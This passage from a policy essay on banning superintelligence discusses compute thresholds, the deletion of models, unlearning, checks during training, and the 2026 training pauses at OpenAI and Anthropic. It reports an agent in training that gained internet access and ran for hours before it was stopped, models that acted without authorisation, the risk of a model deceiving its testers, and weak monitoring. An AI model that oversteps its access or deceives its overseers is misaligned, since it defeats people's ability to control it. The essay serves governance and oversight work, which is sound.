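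Sanders bases his case for acting early on uncertainty. He calls it "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next, and irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems if their own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar adds that no other industry sets safety rules through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". These are good reasons to require permission before training, but weaker reasons to punish a developer that had permission and did not expect the result.

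Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach", and has urged the United States and China to reach an enforceable deal. Casar acknowledged that others oppose a mandatory American pause without such a deal. An international agreement limiting chips and training compute would be easier to verify than one limiting capabilities, which would require foreign inspectors to test each country's most secret models.

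Hernandez predicted in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that any ban would imitate the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring. The list stops companies from selling or using such systems but not from building them, and the penalties are mostly fines. The Sanders and Casar bill instead covers development and allows prison sentences. Hernandez also predicted that politicians would turn to compute limits because compute is easy to measure, and the bill does use them.

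### How compute thresholds go wrong

*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the mismatch between a proxy and its purpose the "governance misspecification problem" and gives compute thresholds as an example. The term borrows from AI safety research, where a system may follow its literal instructions but defeat its designers' purpose.

Developers can estimate training compute with the formula C ≈ 6·N·D, where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes, and 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 8 trillion tokens uses about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. If post-training adds another 10%, the total is about 1.06 × 10^25, just over it. A law therefore has to specify whether post-training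 counts. California's law and the European Commission's guidance both count it.

Some ways of improving a model barely affect the total. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's abilities. Training a small model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Better tools and extra computation when the model is used do not count towards the total.

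As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models. Researchers estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes would take only 10^25 about 27 months later. If the threshold stays the same, developers could then produce that capability without reaching it.

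Thresholds can also cover too much, since a very large model that predicts the weather may be harmless. The EU addresses both kinds of error by treating its threshold as a presumption. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in January 2027, while S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition.

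An inaccurate threshold does much less damage when crossing it only triggers a duty to notify or test. In Europe, the developer of a harmless weather model trained with more than 10^25 operations would have some paperwork to complete, whereas a ban at that level would prevent anyone from building the model. An outright compute ban is easiest to justify if lawmakers, like MIRI, want to stop nearly all frontier training, because they then accept that harmless projects will stop too.

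The Commission's guidance also uses compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule is convenient for paperwork, but a capability ban should cover anyone who knowingly adds a banned capability, however little compute they use, because a small amount of further training can remove safeguards or restore a hidden ability.

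### Destroying a finished model

A ban has to deal with the model as well as the people who made it. According to the September 3 summary of the Sanders and Casar bill, the bill would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, from other systems.

American regulators have made companies destroy models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, and confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW agreed to pay $1.5m and destroy algorithms built on data collected from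 children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition data and the models based on it, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

These cases show that deletion is a workable legal remedy. But they concerned how companies had obtained or used people's data, so nobody had to determine what the models could do. The FTC also wanted to deny the companies the benefit of their misconduct, which it could largely do even if a forgotten backup survived. A capability ban is different because one surviving copy of a dangerous model could defeat its purpose.

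Copies are easy to make and hide. If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Inspectors can check a developer's storage, access logs and backups, but they cannot prove that nobody took a copy. Their evidence is much better if the developer has kept the weights on a few monitored machines since training began. If a model is already public, an order against the original developer can do little more than stop that developer from hosting and improving it.

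A deletion order also has to cover more than the final file. If a developer deletes a model that took 100 days to train but keeps the snapshot from day 95, it can recreate the model in about five days. Models trained on the banned model's answers may also share its abilities. The FTC's order against Everalbum covered anything developed even partly with the photos, and a capability ban could similarly cover late snapshots and models derived from the banned one. The developer would still have its data, code and experience, so it would also need to be ordered not to repeat the training run.

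Immediate deletion can't be reversed on appeal, and it destroys the best evidence of whether the test was right. A court could instead order the developer to stop using the model and encrypt the weights, with the regulator and a third party each holding part of the key. Independent testers could then examine a copy under supervision, and deletion would follow the final decision. If even a sealed copy poses an unacceptable risk, the regulator should be able to destroy the model sooner, and a developer that later proves the model was lawful could receive compensation.

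The "corporate death penalty" in the September summary, which usually means forcing a company to dissolve, could get in the way of all this. A dissolved developer has no security staff to protect the weights, which its creditors may regard as its most valuable asset. A court should therefore transfer custody of the weights before it closes the company.

### Removing the capability

A developer that has spent billions on a model would much rather remove one ability than destroy the whole model. Researchers try to do this through unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it can no longer answer certain questions or perform certain tasks. It is hard to tell whether the ability is gone or the model has only stopped showing it.

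In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from a model. They applied existing unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and then tested them on the others. If the information had been removed, retraining on some facts should not have restored the others. For facts learned in pre-training, retraining restored 88% of the models' original accuracy. A regulator that checked only whether the modified model still answered the questions would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

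Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training seems to last longer. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues trained models from the start on data without texts that could help with biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with web access might regain much of the ability. The method also requires a new training run, and it suits specific knowledge better than general skills. For example, there is no obvious set of documents to leave out that would stop a model that programs well from finding security flaws.

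The first Sanders and Casar summary usefully covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the banned level. A statute could define "easily" more exactly by stating how hard testers must try to restore the capability. If the original training run cost $4bn, for example, the law might require them to spend up to 1% of that ($40m) on retraining and new tools. The model would become lawful only if they failed. The required effort should be higher for a model whose weights the developer planned to publish, since strangers could keep trying for years.

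Once a developer has successfully removed a banned capability, its duty to restrict access to the model should end, but it should still be liable for earlier violations, such as hiding a forecast or skipping a test. A developer that followed every required step, reported the capability and then removed it should not be liable for having briefly possessed the model.

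## Checks during training: proposals and developers' practice

Removing a dangerous ability from a finished model is difficult, so several proposals involve testing the model during training and stopping the run in time. No AI law yet requires a developer to get permission to continue a run it has started. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed their own training, which gives some evidence of how such stops work in practice.

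### Testing at compute intervals

The simplest design ties tests to training compute. Anthropic adopted it in September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on testing its models and acting on the results. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as the number of operations, so if a new technique halves the compute needed for a given performance, each operation counts twice. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from post-training and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute.

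These intervals leave long gaps within a single run. Suppose a developer's last tested model used 10^25 operations, and the developer now uses the same methods for a run of 10^26 operations that takes 100 days at a constant speed. The fourfold rule would require a test on day 40, but the next test would fall at 1.6 × 10^26 operations, after the run has ended. The doubling rule would require tests on days 20, 40 and 80. The gaps grow towards the end of the run, when the model is likely to be most capable. A law could instead require a test after every tenth of the planned run.

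Anthropic tried to cover the gaps between tests with a safety buffer. It aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed could then quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still have only two-thirds of the dangerous amount. This works only if the capability rises predictably with compute. In the forecasting experiments, performance on many tasks did not, and a steep jump could make a model dangerous between two tests.

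### Outside tests before a model grows

*AI Regulation*, a blueprint by Shahar Avin of the Cambridge research programme AI:FAR, proposes that outsiders do the testing. A developer planning a large model would first estimate the risk from its expected capabilities. It would need permission if the risk was high, and training the model would be a serious crime if the risk was very high. Compute providers would check their customers and block developers on a sanctions list.

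A developer with permission starts with the smallest version of the model worth testing and gives it to outside evaluators. If the model shows unexpected risky behaviour, the developer must stop, report to the regulator and publish a warning to other researchers. Otherwise, the developer trains successively larger versions up to the planned size, submitting saved copies for testing along the way. Further checks follow before the developer specialises the model for particular tasks and before release.

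Under Avin's blueprint, whether a developer commits a crime depends on its forecast. A developer honestly surprised by what its model can do would have to stop and report, but would not have committed a crime. The blueprint therefore avoids strict liability for unforeseeable results, but a developer could still gain by understating the risk in its forecast, and an auditor would have to catch that.

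The weakness is that the steps between sizes have to be small enough for warning signs to appear. Avin lists one danger that the blueprint does not address: a model that starts to deceive its testers between two steps without any earlier sign.

### Compute released in licensed increments

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes metering the computation used on a model. A regulator would license a certain amount, and the chips would stop working on the model when it ran out unless the regulator renewed the licence. Features in the chips would enforce this, much as phones block unapproved system software. The same features could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

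Under a metered licence, a training run would stop if the regulator did not respond, so a developer could not finish the run before a slow regulator acted. By contrast, DTE had finished its overhaul at the Monroe power station before the Environmental Protection Agency sued.

That protection would delay the developer. If a 100-day run needed ten licences and the regulator took three days over each renewal, the chips would stand idle for 27 days. The developer could apply before each licence ran out, but then the regulator would be judging a snapshot several days older than the model in training. If post-training adds only 10% to the total compute, one licence could cover all of it, so a licence should also lapse when the developer changes its training method.

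Keep the Future Human proposes combining the meter with a hard cap of 10^27 operations per model. It accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but prefers a cap partly because a developer that has spent heavily on building a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, whatever the tests show.

The proposal also includes strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable. Only size is certain before training. The developer would have to test the finished model to be sure of the other properties, so it would have a reason to test but could not rely on the exemption when deciding to start training.

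### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI stopped work on its models several times. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored some access.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This form of post-training rewards a model for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company experimented at a smaller scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the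 "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before it had proof, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold for this capability. A capability ban could use the same sequence, with restrictions starting at the first credible sign and a final finding later. But OpenAI's framework allowed it to prepare Astra for release with stronger safeguards, whereas under a ban the finding would have made the model illegal.

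OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models and decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but had not met the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour.

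In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. Yet the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. That rule may not have applied in September, because OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than earlier ones. A legal duty to stop would need a deadline for every alert.

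OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system it built to stop models faster. The system connects all the research jobs in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails, as they would if a licence expired under the metering proposal. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This avoids waiting for a human decision, but dangerous capabilities are rarely as easy to identify as internet access, so people would still have to interpret the tests for them.

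OpenAI now also reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. A regulator could still require the documents and reject any without evidence, as the FDA can block a drug trial over missing information.

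These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covered.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A revision in October 2024 still required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but lengthened the interval for testing fine-tuning and similar improvements from three months to six. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

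In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitments to pause with a promise of regular risk reports. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. This argument has some force for a single company, but it is also a reason for a law, because a pause that applied to every developer would not give the lead to a rival in the same country.

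Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Its record that summer was less reassuring. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems because the test environments had been set up incorrectly. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. It was able to find the breaches later because it had complete logs, but nobody had caught them as they happened.

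Nine months after giving up its promise, Anthropic delayed a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 that pre-training of its next model would start at least six weeks late, in January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

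Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A gap between the two figures is to be expected, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continued during the delay.

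The forecast is a good reason not to treat one company's delay as a way of slowing AI, but it does little to weaken the case for delay as a check. Securing the servers before training mainly prevents anyone from stealing the model while the security work is unfinished.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei proposes writing a wait of 60 to 90 days into law. Two cases support the longer period. OpenAI announced that Astra had a critical capability 25 days after suspecting it, and six weeks passed between wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's decision not to release it generally. With a 14-day wait, either model could have been helping to build its successor before its developer reached a conclusion.

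### A threshold decision on a finished model

Anthropic's policy still contains capability thresholds, and in November 2026 the company had to apply one to Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model could not substantially help someone create novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons.

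The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance, meaning a jump in ability from one model to the next that is much larger than the trend. The tests measure a model that already exists, so if Mythos 5.2 had made such a jump, Anthropic would have learned of it only once it had the model.

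A lower threshold can serve as an early warning, since a developer whose model crosses it knows to test more often. Anthropic got such a warning about biology from Opus 5.5. But nobody knows how much more training it takes for a model to go from helping with known weapons to helping with novel ones, and the amount may differ between models. The decision on Mythos 5.2 therefore shows that a company can apply a threshold carefully, but not whether the same tests would have been useful on a half-trained snapshot.

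### What outsiders could verify

All these judgments came from companies assessing their own models. In October 2026 METR published a review of a claim in Anthropic's risk report that the danger of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

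That is an awkward basis for letting training continue, because the next run is meant to make the model more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on published reports would have formed too favourable a view.

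Both companies have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to employees', and Amodei wants the law to require them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is close to the outside testing in Avin's blueprint, except that the evaluators cannot order a company to stop.

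The new practices also may not be enforceable. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, but the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk procedures to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI adopted most of its training safeguards later that year. If they remain outside the framework, OpenAI could abandon them without breaking it.

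### Would a check catch the capability in time?

| When (2026) | What stopped | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By July | Staff access to an OpenAI model for long tasks | Behaviour that earlier tests had missed |
| By August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and its largest planned run | A security incident, and signs that Astra might cross a threshold |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent gained limited internet access |
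| November to January | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Security and alignment below a new standard |

Developers can clearly pause. They have interrupted post-training, postponed pre-training and abandoned a run, and both companies are still among the leaders. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, and companies that choose when to pause can avoid pausing when it would be most expensive. Still, a developer would now struggle to argue that a legal duty to stop was unworkable.

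The pauses are much weaker evidence that a check would find a banned capability before training ended. Only the August pause was even partly a response to signs of a capability in a model still under development, and OpenAI was also responding to a security incident at the time. The others followed unwanted behaviour or a decision to raise standards. A capability that every test missed would not have caused a pause, so nobody can tell from this record how often capabilities go undetected.

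A regulator could measure it by testing old snapshots. Whenever a finished model turned out to have a dangerous capability, testers could run the halfway test on a snapshot saved midway through its training. The testers should not know which snapshots came from dangerous models, or they might try harder with those.

Reliable figures would take a long time to collect. In the economic example, a halfway check had to catch at least 65% of banned models to make the run worthwhile. If the check flagged eight out of ten snapshots from banned models, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. If it continued to flag 80%, the regulator would need snapshots from more than 40 banned models to be reasonably sure that the true rate was at least 65%.
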